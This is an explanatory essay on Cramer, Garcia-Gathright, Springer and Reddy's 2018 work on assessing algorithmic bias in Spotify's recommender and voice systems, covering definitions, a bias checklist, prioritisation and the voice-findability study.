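# Cramer, Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Reddy on Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in Practice (2018)

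## What did the two 2018 pieces argue, and what did they mean by bias?

Algorithmic bias is, roughly, unfair treatment of some people or groups by a computer system. Researchers have written about it since at least the 1990s, and interest grew quickly in the 2010s as machine learning (software that picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) spread into lending, hiring and web search. The problem is less obvious in recommender systems, which choose the songs, films or products that a user sees first and so affect, for example, which musicians find an audience.

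In 2018 researchers at the music-streaming company Spotify and one at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published two related pieces on why research on algorithmic bias was hard to use inside a company. One, "Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias – But Before We Get There", exists in two versions. Springer, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer (2017) wrote the longer version for a symposium on the user experience of AI. It carries a 2017 copyright line, but the symposium met at Stanford University on 26–28 March 2018, according to *Reports on the 2018 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (2018). AAAI, the artificial-intelligence association that runs the series, encourages speculative work and work in progress there (AAAI, 2018), and the paper describes its approach as "early". Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018) released a shorter version in September 2018 and presented it on 6 October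 at a workshop on responsible recommendation in Vancouver.

The other piece, *Assessing and addressing algorithmic bias in practice* (Cramer, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2018), is a six-page article in the magazine *Interactions* (volume 25, issue 6, pages 58–63). Sravana Reddy joined the other three authors for this article only. Cramer, Garcia-Gathright and Reddy then helped to run a conference tutorial. The tutorial's slides, *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic ‘fairness’ into practice* (Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, 2019), cite both pieces together as the origin of a checklist, a table of kinds of bias that a product team fills in for its own system.

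Henriette Cramer, who is connected to all of this work, led research on voice interaction at Spotify. By 2023 she was Director of Algorithmic Impact in its Trust & Safety team, according to Spotify's *Responsibly Balancing What Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations*. She has since left Spotify. Digital Futures' *Safe(r) AI* (2026), the notice for a seminar she gave that February, lists her as the founder of PaperMoon AI.

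### The argument

Springer and colleagues start from the problem that product teams could use little of the growing discussion about bias. As examples of the increasing calls to action, they list the AI Now Institute, a workshop on fairness in machine learning that had grown into a full conference, new guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery, and a new conference on AI, ethics and society. They thought the attention was great, but that the calls were "still very hard to apply".

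Part of the difficulty was that useful research was spread across fields that did not share a vocabulary. One classification of biases came from a 1996 computing journal, another from research on the web, and another from people who study social-media data. An engineer trying to address bias would struggle to keep up with all of these fields, and might then find that a published method did not fit the product. There was also no standard process for turning a vague worry into a measured problem and then fixing it. In many cases, the authors write, methods for assessing a bias did not exist yet, let alone methods for correcting it.

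They conclude from this that teams needed lightweight tools they could adapt before they could correct much. Springer and colleagues also emphasize the teams themselves because "prescribing specific methods from afar will not work". An outside expert with a ready-made model will certainly find biases, they concede, but will not know what else breaks when somebody changes a dataset that other services depend on.

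The "there" in the subtitle is the point at which a team can assess and address a bias. Before that, the team has to agree on what "bias" means, look for candidate problems, decide which matter most and find a valid way to measure them. Cramer was still making this point in 2022 in *Challenges in Translating Research to Practice for Evaluating Fairness & Bias*, a talk with two colleagues about the steps that must come before mitigating a bias.

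The paper itself offers little evidence for its thesis. The authors draw on "conversations with Machine Learning-oriented product teams" and their own reading, but they don't say how many teams they spoke to or how they conducted the conversations. The paper is best read as a report from experience, mostly at one company. The authors ask teams to consider starting on narrow cases with imperfect measurements, which is a fair reply to a sceptic who says it suits a company to believe that "the tools do not exist yet". Complaints about the lack of settled tools were also not limited to Spotify or to 2018. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at large technology companies, and the interviewees still describe the metrics and best practices as constantly evolving.

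The line about prescribing from afar is too strong, though. Holstein and colleagues make a similar case for researchers working inside product groups, but they add in a footnote that external critiques "can be extremely impactful" and give outside audits as examples. An outsider may be able to show that a system is failing even when badly placed to repair it.

### Bias as unfairness, bias as a characteristic

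A team needs to define bias before it can look for it, but Springer and colleagues found that researchers use the word in different ways. Some mean unfair discrimination, while others mean only that a system has certain characteristics, whether or not its makers intended them.

In the neutral sense of the word, every dataset and every application of machine learning is biased. The authors adopt this as a working principle. They argue that no dataset represents the world completely and that the people who build a system cannot avoid trade-offs. For example, a streaming service's log of what people played leaves out everyone who does not use the service, and it records choices people made from the options the service showed them.

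Later explanations of "biased" help answer the reasonable worry that a word applying to everything distinguishes nothing. On the closing slide of the Vancouver talk, *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias*, Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018) explain it as having characteristics "we can influence". The 2019 tutorial uses the phrase "influenced by (non-)decisions". On this reading, the claim that all data is biased means that people made decisions, or failed to make them, at many points. A team can go back to each point and ask whether it would do the same again, which is a practical question for an engineer and doesn't begin with an accusation.

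To engineers, "bias" can also have a technical meaning. In machine learning it usually refers to errors in estimation, or to samples that over- or under-represent a population, as the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo Australia (2017). So a team told "your system is biased" might take it as a remark about sampling or design, or as a charge of discrimination.

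The Vancouver talk used two examples to distinguish intended biases from unfair ones. A playlist of new music is intentionally biased towards recent tracks, while a system that under-represents certain genres has a bias that "can be argued to be unfair".

A song from 1974 has no chance of a place on the playlist, but nobody has grounds for complaint, because listeners open it to hear what is new. The genre example is harder and needs its hedge, "can be argued", because whether a genre is under-represented depends on the baseline. If jazz makes up 10% of the tracks in a catalogue, 3% of what listeners ask for by name and 5% of what the system recommends, it gets half its share measured against the catalogue but well over its share measured against requests. Holstein and colleagues propose requests as one possible baseline, warn that the music industry is not balanced to begin with, and say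 that some genres should sometimes be under-represented because listeners have a better experience that way. They reuse both examples from the talk and add that deciding requires product knowledge, domain knowledge and judgement.

The examples also show a weakness in the distinction. Springer and colleagues write "unfair/unintended" as though the two words meant the same thing, but a bias can be one without the other. A team could deliberately keep a genre off its main playlists because the staff dislike it, which would be intended and unfair, while many unintended effects harm nobody. The two examples could also describe a single product. A playlist that favours recent tracks will tend to under-represent any genre whose listeners mostly play old recordings, such as classical music, so the genre gap follows from the team's choice to favour recent tracks. Asking whether a bias was intended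 is a good way to find cases worth examining, but it does not settle whether they are fair.

### From "systematic" to "systemic"

Cramer and colleagues take their definition of unfair bias from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 used the word "bias" for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. On their account, quoted in *Bias in Computer Systems, and Beyond*, a blog post from the software firm Atomic Object, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable grounds. This test handles the new-music playlist better than intention does, because a track's age is a reasonable ground for leaving it off a list of new tracks.

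Springer and colleagues' working definition is discrimination that is "systemic and unfair", which changes only one word of the original, "systematic". They explain that algorithmic bias often comes from oversight, and that "systematic" implies a specific biased intent.

The point about oversight is surely right, but it is doubtful that "systematic" implies intent. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many has a systematic error that nobody intended. The original framework did not depend on intent either. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) distinguish preexisting biases, which have roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes; technical biases, which arise from technical constraints; and emergent biases, which arise in a context of use. A designer can produce any of these without meaning to. The new word, "systemic", is more tactful, since a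 product team may well hear "systematic discrimination" as an allegation of malice. But it also suggests a fault that runs through a whole organisation or society, which is much larger than one careless sampling decision.

The authors were not very consistent about the change. In the September version, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues quoted the "systemic" wording as Friedman and Nissenbaum's own, without the explanation. They also applied it specifically to biased outcomes, while the symposium paper had applied it to algorithmic bias in general. A month later, the slides in Vancouver quoted the original "systematically".

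### Two kinds of harm

Friedman and Nissenbaum's test fits a system that grants or withholds something, but it fits less well when a system demeans a group and no particular person loses a job or a loan. To cover such cases, the authors used in their talks a distinction that Crawford had drawn with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach in a 2017 paper and had made widely known in her keynote at that year's NIPS machine-learning conference. The distinction is between harms of allocation, which withhold opportunities or resources from certain groups, and harms of representation, which reinforce the subordination of a group along lines of identity, for example through stereotypes.

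Harms of allocation are easier to measure than harms of representation. According to the publisher Packt's summary of the keynote, an allocation happens at a definite moment and can be counted, while harms of representation slowly affect attitudes and beliefs and are harder to formalise. If a streaming company's recommender passes over a genre, musicians in that genre lose plays, which the company can count. But play counts may not reveal a problem if the recommender keeps presenting women as singers and men as producers.

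Holstein and colleagues later used a longer list of harms that adds poor quality of service, as when a product works less well for some users. They note that several harms can occur together.

### Representative of which world?

In the symposium paper, Springer and colleagues start from a definition of bias in data (as opposed to bias in a system's behaviour) by Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues, who describe it as a systemic distortion "that compromises its representativeness". Springer and colleagues object that, by this standard, data that mirrors the world perfectly has no bias, even though it records the unfair disadvantage that exists in the world. A system that learns from such data may repeat or amplify the unfairness.

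The paper's two working definitions of bias can conflict. A team can remove every distortion from its data and still end up with a system that discriminates unfairly. To prevent that, it may have to distort the data on purpose. Cramer and colleagues accept this, and say that "biasing" data against existing biases may be important. They cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer derives from large amounts of text to represent words. Embeddings can absorb sexism from that text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for ways to remove it.

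Image search shows how quickly correcting bias becomes a question of values. In 2015 Google's image search returned almost entirely men for "CEO", and Google later changed the algorithm to give a more balanced result, according to Gizmodo's report on Crawford's keynote. Most chief executives were men, so results in exact proportion would also have shown mostly men. Those results would have been accurate, but they would still have taught schoolgirls who searched for the word to think of chief executives as men. An even split would have overstated how many chief executives were women. One name for this kind of repair is "scrubbing to neutral", but someone has to decide what counts as neutral, because it can't be determined from the data.

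Springer and colleagues answer by adding two qualifications to the definition. Data should be as representative as is "necessary for the application at hand", and perhaps it should reflect the world that teams would like to represent. The first qualification is mostly technical. A speech recogniser needs enough recordings of each accent to process it accurately, whatever share of the population has that accent, and a team can test whether there are enough.

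The reference to the world that teams would like to represent gives the choice of that world to the team that builds the product, and the authors don't argue that the choice belongs there. They don't say what should happen when engineers, musicians and listeners want different worlds, or how anyone outside the company would find out which world the team had picked. Taken literally, the amended definition even implies that data reproducing the music industry as it stands has no bias if the team is content with that industry. The authors probably did not mean this, and the "perhaps" suggests that they knew the idea was unfinished.

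They did not finish it that year. The shorter version keeps Olteanu's definition as a starting point and leaves out the dilemma. The Vancouver slides state only that a fair outcome "is not obvious" and that stakeholders may see fairness differently. By 2019 Holstein and colleagues were advising teams to involve diverse stakeholders when defining a system's task, but they did not specify who decides. Their open research questions included how companies should choose which tasks to pursue and which to avoid.

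## How can a product team find its biases and decide which to tackle first?

Once a team has agreed on what it means by bias, it has to look for examples in its own product. Springer and colleagues suggest three "entry points" for this search: the input data, the decisions behind the algorithm and the team, and the outcomes, such as very good recommendations in one genre and poorer ones in another.

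Cramer and colleagues argue that a team can examine the data and the decisions before a project starts, but can only examine outcomes later. A dataset has gaps whether or not anyone has built something with it. But to find out whether a recommender serves jazz listeners badly, a team needs a recommender, or at least a model that predicts what one would do. It also needs some knowledge of jazz listeners and a metric that captures how well they are served. The researchers warn that working out which metrics are valid can be a very large project in itself.

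The division is less clear-cut in practice. Before a project, a team can only inspect its plans, because it hasn't yet chosen a model whose settings it could inspect. Long before it can measure anything, it can also write down which listeners it expects to serve badly, a step the authors later included in their checklist.

### Where the categories came from

Most of the biases that the authors ask about come from two existing taxonomies. One, by Olteanu and colleagues, covers problems with social data, which means the content that users produce, the connections between them and the logs of what they do, such as a streaming service's record of plays. Springer and colleagues listed ten entries from this taxonomy. These include population bias, where the people in the data differ from the people a team cares about, and biases introduced when someone collects, processes or interprets the data.

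The idea that bias runs in a cycle comes from the web researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates. His taxonomy has six types of bias (activity, data, sampling, algorithm, interface and self-selection), and each stage feeds biased data into the next, which adds its own bias. On a streaming service, for example, a minority of heavy users might produce most of the plays, so the log mostly reflects their taste. The team samples the log and trains a recommender on the sample. The app shows a few of the results at the top of the screen, listeners choose from what they see, and those choices become next month's log.

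As an invented example, suppose a genre has 20% of all plays, and a recommender gives it only three-quarters of its share of past plays. Half of all listening comes from recommendations and half from searches, where the genre keeps its 20%. Its share falls to 17.5% after one round and about 16.6% after two, and eventually settles at 16%, although nobody's taste has changed. Collecting more of the same listening data would not help, but correcting the recommender would bring the genre back to 20%. Springer and colleagues want roughly this kind of help from the taxonomy, because it is hard to see where to intervene in a cycle, and splitting it into stages gives a team somewhere to start.

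Cramer and colleagues found Friedman and Nissenbaum's preexisting, technical and emergent biases harder to act on, because those categories do not "point to underlying causes". This complaint is slightly odd, since the categories sort biases by where they come from. The problem is more that an engineer can't do much about a cause like "social attitudes", but can change the code for a sampling step. A team can still use the emergent category as a reminder to check for bias again whenever its product reaches new people, since a recommender that works in one country may fail in the next. Cramer and colleagues did not discard the older scheme either. In the 2019 tutorial, Holstein and colleagues list it among the sources for the questions about outcomes.

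### The checklist

In the tutorial's slides, the checklist has nine questions about data, two about the algorithm and the team, and two about outcomes. Six of the data questions match entries in Olteanu's catalogue, and the other three (interface, sampling and self-selection) match stages in Baeza-Yates's cycle. The authors also drew on proposals for standard documents to accompany datasets, and on discussions inside the company.

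The table lists the questions, paraphrased, with answers for an invented case in which a German streaming service launches in Brazil with a recommender trained on its German listeners' plays.

| Entry point | Question | What the team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Population: do the people in the data differ from the target population? | All the plays come from Germany. |
| Data | Behaviour: do people act differently across platforms or contexts? | Brazilians may listen more on phones. |
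| Data | Time: do populations or habits change? | The log has a peak at Christmas and none at Carnival. |
| Data | Redundancy: are there duplicates, near-duplicates or bots? | One Brazilian hit is in the catalogue as five releases, which splits its play count. |
| Data | Content production: does the content in the data differ in wording or structure from what the team wants to surface? | The model has mostly seen German and English titles. |
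| Data | Linking: do connections between users affect the data? | New listeners follow nobody yet. |
| Data | Interface: do design and ranking affect what people choose? | Germans mostly played the top five items on the home page. |
| Data | Sampling: do sampling choices introduce a bias? | The team trains only on accounts older than a year. |
| Data | Self-selection: who would not take part? | People without a credit card. |
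| Algorithm and team | Parameters: what side effects will the model and its settings have? | The model ignores tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays, which removes most Brazilian artists. |
| Algorithm and team | Composition: would the team recognise "obvious" problems? | Nobody on the team speaks Portuguese. |
| Outcomes | Content and creators: which gaps does the team intend, and which does it want to avoid? | Fewer German songs is intended. Few plays for local artists is not. |
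| Outcomes | Users: for whom will this work well, and for whom will it not? | Well for fans of American pop, badly for fans of *sertanejo*, Brazilian country music. |

Each answer starts a row, and the team then fills in the rest. In the September version, Springer and colleagues ask the team to assess how the bias may affect the project's outcome, how to prioritise mitigating it, and what the potential solutions are. The Vancouver slides add risks and benefits, and the 2019 slides add a question about how the team would assess the bias. For the 1,000-play threshold, the team might note that local artists will hardly appear, that it can check this by counting how many of their tracks pass, and that it could lower the threshold in new markets. It should also note what the threshold was for, since it may have kept out spam and mislabelled files that a lower one would let back in.

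Asking nine questions about the data and two about the algorithm and team fits how practitioners work. Holstein and colleagues surveyed 267 practitioners and found that 73% of those who had tried to fix a fairness problem had concentrated on collecting more training data.

The invented case also shows that the rows are not independent. The answers on population, sampling and the play threshold all concern the lack of Brazilian plays in the log. A team that counted thirteen separate findings would overcount, and it might fix the cause listed in one row while another still produced the same result. For instance, if it lowered the threshold but kept training on year-old accounts, it would wait a year for its first Brazilian data.

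### Why ranking is harder than finding

Springer and colleagues write that teams often find too many possible biases to tackle at once. Some call for a fairly simple change, such as sampling training data differently. Others are long-term problems, such as a widely used metric that turns out to be much less predictive for some subpopulations. The team then has to decide which to address first.

"Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in Practice" probably overstates how well a team can find its own biases. In the survey, 62% of respondents said that help with identifying the relevant subpopulations would be very or extremely useful. One practitioner said that without a central list of what could go wrong, a team releases its model and learns of a problem "if someone raises hell". Another could tell that an image collection had too few pictures of a Taiwanese celebrity, but couldn't fix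 it without knowing what the person looked like. A team can therefore list many candidate biases and still miss the important ones. The checklist's question about team composition at least allows for this, although a team with a blind spot is badly placed to answer it.

Cramer et al. suggest ranking biases by level of harm, how widespread they are, and business priorities, but offer no formula. They warn that ranking by the size of the affected group alone would itself be a bias, and they accept that a slightly worse experience for some group may not be fixable or worth the effort.

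They stopped short of a formula, probably because its result would depend on how the team scores each harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a million listeners. One bias makes recommendations slightly stale for 40% of them. Another makes the service nearly useless for 2%, because search fails in their language. If the team multiplies harm by headcount and gives the mild harm a score of 1, the mild bias totals 400,000. The severe bias totals 200,000 if the team scores its harm at 10, so the mild bias goes first. At a score of 30 it totals 600,000, and the severe bias goes first. The order depends on whether a nearly useless service is more than twenty times as bad as slightly stale recommendations, which the team can't determine from listening logs.

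Even the choice of scale can determine which bias the team tackles first without anyone noticing. If the team scores severity from 1 to 5, as many companies do with risks, the severe bias can never total more than 100,000, so the bias affecting the 2% will always rank lower. A team that always started with the worst-affected group would get the opposite order, but it would have to accept that it might spend a year on a handful of people. Either approach is defensible, but the team should know which one it is using.

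Business priorities can change the order again. The problem affecting the 2% moves up if they live in a market where the company wants to grow. It moves down if the company is about to leave that market, which is hard to justify on grounds of fairness because the harm is the same. A team that ignored business priorities would probably get nothing approved, but the team should record them separately from harm so that later readers can see which decided the case.

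In the September version the authors add that teams should anticipate how biases compound. Listeners whom the service fails will leave, so later data will include fewer plays from their group. The next model will then serve the group's remaining members worse. By next year the 2% may be 1%, and any ranking by headcount will give the group even lower priority.

### Do checklists change what teams do?

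By 2019, Cramer and colleagues had mixed views of the checklist, and their advice was to "simplify, and simplify some more". They had found that a tool that teaches people about bias isn't necessarily one they can use day to day. Teams learned about bias from general frameworks, but not which problems were priorities in their particular domain. Who owned the data, the model or the product mattered just as much, because the owner can fix or break it.

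Cramer, Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Reddy tried to help teams choose which groups and outcomes to examine. For musicians, the slides suggest comparing streams by gender, popularity, genre and locality. For listeners, they suggest asking whether a product works across musical tastes, subcultures, genders, ages and new markets. *Translation, Tracks and Data* (2019), a conference case study by Cramer, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, calls the checklist a prototype and describes it alongside dashboards for measuring outcomes at scale. The tutorial doesn't report how many teams completed the checklist or whether any product changed because of it.

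A year later, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) undertook a larger effort with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They drafted a checklist after 14 interviews, then revised it over two rounds of workshops in which participants marked the items that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. They write that few earlier checklists seem to have involved practitioners in the design, and cite the Spotify checklist as an exception.

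The Spotify checklist is organized by entry points, whereas the one by Madaio and colleagues follows the stages of a project, from first idea to maintenance after launch, and ties each stage to meetings that teams already hold. It also includes an early question about whether the system should exist, and repeated prompts to consider abandoning development if the team can't reduce a harm. The Spotify checklist has no such question. That omission matters little for a playlist, but it would be serious for a system that predicts crime, for example.

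Practitioners liked the idea of a checklist mainly because it would make raising a problem part of the process. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set moment to speak up. Practitioners also feared that teams would tick the boxes and consider themselves fair. Madaio and colleagues found a precedent in aviation, where pilots skipped or bundled items they thought redundant and missed critical actions. They conclude that a checklist isn't enough without a supportive organisation and room for teams to adapt it. They studied what practitioners wanted from a checklist but left testing it on real projects for later.

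There is still little direct evidence that such checklists work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. They report that early studies found fairness checklists rarely entered daily work, while a 2024 study observed data scientists and product managers customising the items and building them into their existing tools. However, 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore offers decent evidence that people use checklists more, but very weak evidence that their products are fairer as a result.

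In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues describe what they saw during about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023. It had templates, training and a governance team for responsible AI, but staff outside that team largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design template, and another team filled in its assessments afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. The study covers only one organisation, but Madaio's participants had predicted the same failure.

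Nahar and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, so they tried stories instead. They used a language model to write short accounts of unexpected harm from a practitioner's own kind of system. In one, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and added five times as many new categories of harm.

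That is a large effect on finding biases, though it comes from a study session, not a shipped product. But the stories may make it harder to rank biases. The researchers designed them to be severe and surprising, and a team that has just read about a man trapped in a lift may well prioritize a vivid harm over a dull one that affects far more people.

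## How can a team tell unfair treatment from differences in what people want?

The obvious way to measure a bias the team has chosen to work on is to compare groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jazz listeners skip 30% of the tracks a service recommends and pop listeners skip 20%. The recommender may be worse at jazz, or jazz listeners may be fussier and skip 30% of anything. The team can't tell which from the skip rates alone, and it has something to fix only if the recommender is worse at jazz.

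Springer and colleagues call this confound a major struggle in bias research. An audit has to compare groups of users, and those groups may have behaved differently to begin with. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since a million extra skips would only make the two percentages more precise.

### Starting where there is a right answer

Cramer and colleagues suggest looking for problems with a ground truth, a known correct answer against which a team can check the system's output. In their voice-control example, a listener asks for "You Da Baddest", a track by the rapper Future. The speech recogniser converts the request into standard American English, so the service searches for "You're the baddest" and may not find the track. A team can recognise this as an error without knowing what hip-hop fans like, because the listener asked for a specific track.

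Springer and colleagues claim less for this remedy in the September version of the paper than in the earlier symposium version. In the symposium version, they call it "particularly effective" and say that people can either reach a track by voice or they can't. In the September version, they call it only "one way" to proceed and write that some form of ground truth "may sometimes be available". They also add a new sentence: "there is no ground truth of human experience, nor behavior."

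The later wording is better. Even in voice control, a request can work in one accent and fail in another, so the same track can be reachable for some listeners and not for others. And a streaming service mostly recommends music that nobody asked for by name.

Voice also makes it harder to correct recommenders' tendency to favour items that are already popular. Springer and colleagues summarised the problem on a slide for their Vancouver talk as "Voice amplifies what's on top". The usual remedy is to mix some novel or surprising items into the list, which works on a screen, where a listener can glance at ten results. Reading ten results aloud takes too long for somebody who wants to start a song, so a voice service often returns just one.

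Suppose 70% of the people who say a certain title mean a famous song, and 30% mean an obscure one whose title sounds the same. A screen can show both. A voice service that has to pick one, and is designed to be right as often as possible, will play the famous song every time. Each choice is the best guess for that listener, but the obscure song gets none of the plays despite making up 30% of the requests.

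### Finding the tracks that voice missed

In *Play PRBLMS*, Springer and Cramer (2018) studied how often voice requests failed and tried to fix the failures. The title is an example of a difficult request, for the song "PRBLMS" by 6LACK, whose name is pronounced "black". Their team had built an experimental voice app for Spotify, with thousands of users. The app sent each recording to another company's speech recogniser, then passed the transcription to a search engine for tracks. The team couldn't retrain the recogniser or inspect its vocabulary.

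One researcher, a man who spoke standard American English, first tested the app by hand. He asked for each of the 200 most popular tracks in the United States in one week of summer 2017, phrasing every request so that it would succeed if the recogniser got the names right. About 7% of the tracks were hard to find, though he could reach some of them by spelling out or mispronouncing the title.

This doesn't work for a catalogue of millions of tracks, and one man's accent is a poor sample of how people talk. Springer and Cramer therefore looked for tracks that people often played but seldom found by voice. They gave each track a score for what they called voice findability:

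voice findability = log(total streams ÷ voice finds)

Despite the name, a high score suggests that a track is hard to find. The score uses a logarithm because the raw ratios are very unevenly spread, with a few enormous values. The researchers flagged any track whose score was more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

As an invented example, take two tracks with a million streams each. Listeners found one of them by voice 1,000 times and the other 10 times. With logarithms to base 10, their scores are 3 and 5. If the average score is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the cut-off is 3.2 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about 4.5, so only the second track gets a flag. At this cut-off a track with a million streams needs at least 31 voice finds to escape one. (A track with no voice finds at all has no score, because the formula would divide by zero, so a team needs a separate rule for what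 may be its worst cases.)

A cut-off of this kind is relative. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of tracks will lie above it however good or bad the voice app is. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of the size of the problem, and the flags are more useful for choosing which tracks to check.

Springer and Cramer applied the score to the 5,000 most-streamed tracks over 28 days and compared the genres of all the tracks with those of the flagged tracks that had English titles.

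| Genre | Share of all tracks | Share of flagged tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 36% | 58% |
| Pop | 32% | 18% |
| Country | 9% | 12% |
| Classic and modern rock | 12% | 2% |

On these figures, a hip-hop track was nearly three times as likely to be flagged as a pop track. But this still compares behaviour between groups, so the same confound applies. If people mostly used the voice app while cooking and mostly played hip-hop elsewhere, they would find few hip-hop tracks by voice even with a perfect recogniser. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be completely sure the difference comes from the voice app.

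They also sorted the flagged tracks into twelve categories by what was odd about their names. One is dialect and new words, as in "You Da Baddest". Another is sounds that aren't words. When a user imitated the title of Young M.A's "OOOUUU", the recogniser wrote "ooh", which it also wrote for part of a very different title by Lil Pump. A third is wordplay. When users asked for the artist Knowmadic, the recogniser wrote "Nomadic", which is another artist's name.

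The categories help explain why hip-hop and country had a disproportionate share of the flags, since both genres use language in their own ways. They also helped the team choose a fix. Developers could add a limited number of custom words to the recogniser, but Springer and Cramer judged that this would have solved only five of the twelve problems.

### Asking people to say the names

To find out which flags were genuine, Springer and Cramer needed to know what happened when people asked for these tracks. They took the flagged tracks among the 1,000 most popular in the United States, kept those with English titles, and removed those whose titles contained ethnic slurs, which left 50 tracks. They excluded the slurs because they didn't want to pay people to record themselves saying them. That was reasonable for an experiment, but they point out that a working product would have to handle such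 titles, since artists sometimes reclaim slurs.

The researchers then paid online workers 50 cents a task to say the names aloud. For each track they collected at least 15 recordings of the title, 15 of the artist's name, and 15 of a full request in the form "play [track] by [artist]". They ran the recordings through the same speech recogniser the app used, searched for the resulting text, and checked whether the search returned the track the worker had asked for.

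The study's ground truth comes from this crowd test, not the findability score. A low score shows only that few people had found a track by voice, possibly because few had tried. In the crowd test, the researchers chose what each speaker would ask for, so a failure could not be due to taste.

Ten of the 50 tracks were findable, so the score was right about the other 40. The test was also lenient, counting a track as findable if more than a third of the full requests reached it, so some of the ten may still have failed for most speakers.

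This result supports the genre figures, but only indirectly. Suppose a fifth of the flags in the larger set were also false alarms, all of them on hip-hop tracks. Of every 100 flagged tracks, 80 would then be correctly flagged, and 38 of those (about 48%) would be hip-hop, still well above hip-hop's 36% share of all tracks. This calculation assumes that false alarms are as rare among the 5,000 as among the top 1,000, which may not hold because less popular tracks have fewer voice finds, so their scores are probably noisier.

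The researchers also used the recordings to fix the problem. For each track that failed, they checked whether the title or the artist's name had caused the failure, and added its most common transcription as an alias, an extra name that leads to the same track. For instance, with "skater boy" as an alias, a search for those words can find Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi". The team could do this without changing the recogniser.

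They gave aliases to 20 of the 40 tracks, chosen at random, and kept the other 20 as a control group. They then compared voice finds in the seven days before and after the change. The control group matters because tracks picked for having unusually few voice finds would tend to recover a little anyway, and because more people were using the app over time.

Most of the tracks with aliases had what the researchers call "explosive growth" in voice finds. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The reported test statistic implies that at most one of the 20 tracks lost finds and that, if one did, its loss was smaller than the change in any other track. The control group showed no significant change (p = 0.093), and the difference between the two groups was also significant in a model that compared them directly.

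The aliases worked, at least for a week and for popular songs. But the researchers counted how often people found each track overall, and didn't report whether the gains reached speakers with different accents. Choosing the most common transcription favours people who pronounce a name in the most common way. Someone whose accent produces a rarer transcription could get no benefit even if the track's total rose sharply. The study is good evidence about fairness to tracks and their artists, but much weaker evidence about fairness to listeners.

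An alias can also put another artist at a disadvantage. If "nomadic" becomes an alias for Knowmadic, the service has to decide which artist to play when somebody says only the name. Some artists also don't want to be easier to find. Springer and Cramer mention witch house, a genre whose performers may choose names like GL▲SS †33†H to stay obscure, whereas the band Chvrches chose its spelling so people could find it on Google. The crowd test can show that a track is hard to reach, but not whether the artist objects to that.

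The percentages are out of date, since they describe one recogniser in 2017. Two of the control tracks became findable during the study without any intervention, possibly because the company behind the recogniser had updated it. Transcription tools are still improving rapidly, according to CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, although significant gaps remain for languages with little text online. The twelve categories will probably last longer than the percentages, because no amount of training data can settle spellings such as "OOOUUU".

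### Where the right answers run out

In the crowd test, the researchers knew what each speaker wanted because they had assigned it. They can't assign people a taste in music, so a recommender has to guess what people want. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a doctoral dissertation on fairness in recommender systems, Smith (2025) writes that there is rarely a ground truth for a list of recommendations, beyond the assumption that an item was a good recommendation if people engaged with it. A team that makes this assumption is again relying on engagement data, such as the jazz listeners' skip rates.

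In the 2019 tutorial, Holstein and colleagues report that jazz listeners at Spotify spent longer than average on playlists, whether or not the playlists were jazz. Suppose jazz listeners usually stay for 60 minutes and everyone else for 40, and a bad update cuts only the jazz listeners' time, by 10 minutes. A dashboard that compares the groups will show 50 minutes against 40, so jazz listeners will still look better served than everyone else. The team would do better to compare jazz listeners' time with their own past time, although habits also change with the season.

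A randomised experiment avoids the problem of seasons. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, including Cramer, ran one on about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries to test how personalised podcast recommendations affected the diversity of what people played. Randomly assigning users to different recommendations gives the groups the same mix of tastes on average, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the recommendations.

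A team could run the same kind of experiment within each genre. If personalised recommendations add ten minutes of listening for pop fans and two for jazz fans, the gap can't be due to jazz fans generally listening for longer. But the experiment wouldn't show whether jazz fans received worse recommendations or already know what they want to hear and have little use for any.

Musicians present a different problem, because the team needs to know what share of listening a group of artists would have if the service treated them fairly. The team can't work that out from listeners' requests, the baseline that Holstein and colleagues propose, because listeners ask for artists they have heard of, and labels and radio stations strongly influence who those are. A recommender that matched requests exactly would therefore reproduce the industry's imbalance.

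The data on artists is also incomplete. Holstein and colleagues warn that the gaps are linked to popularity, and that a chart can mislead if it omits artists with missing data. Suppose that, of every 100 recommended streams, 60 go to men, 20 to women and 20 to artists whose gender is unrecorded. If the chart omits the last group, it shows women getting 25% of streams. Their true share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and if the omitted artists are mostly obscure, the 25% mainly describes famous ones.

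To fill the gaps, somebody has to decide who counts as a "local" artist and what counts as a genre. The tutorial's presenters raise the options of letting artists identify themselves or not collecting information about them. Asking artists is the more respectful way to fill the gaps, but those who never reply would presumably include many of the artists the company knows least about.

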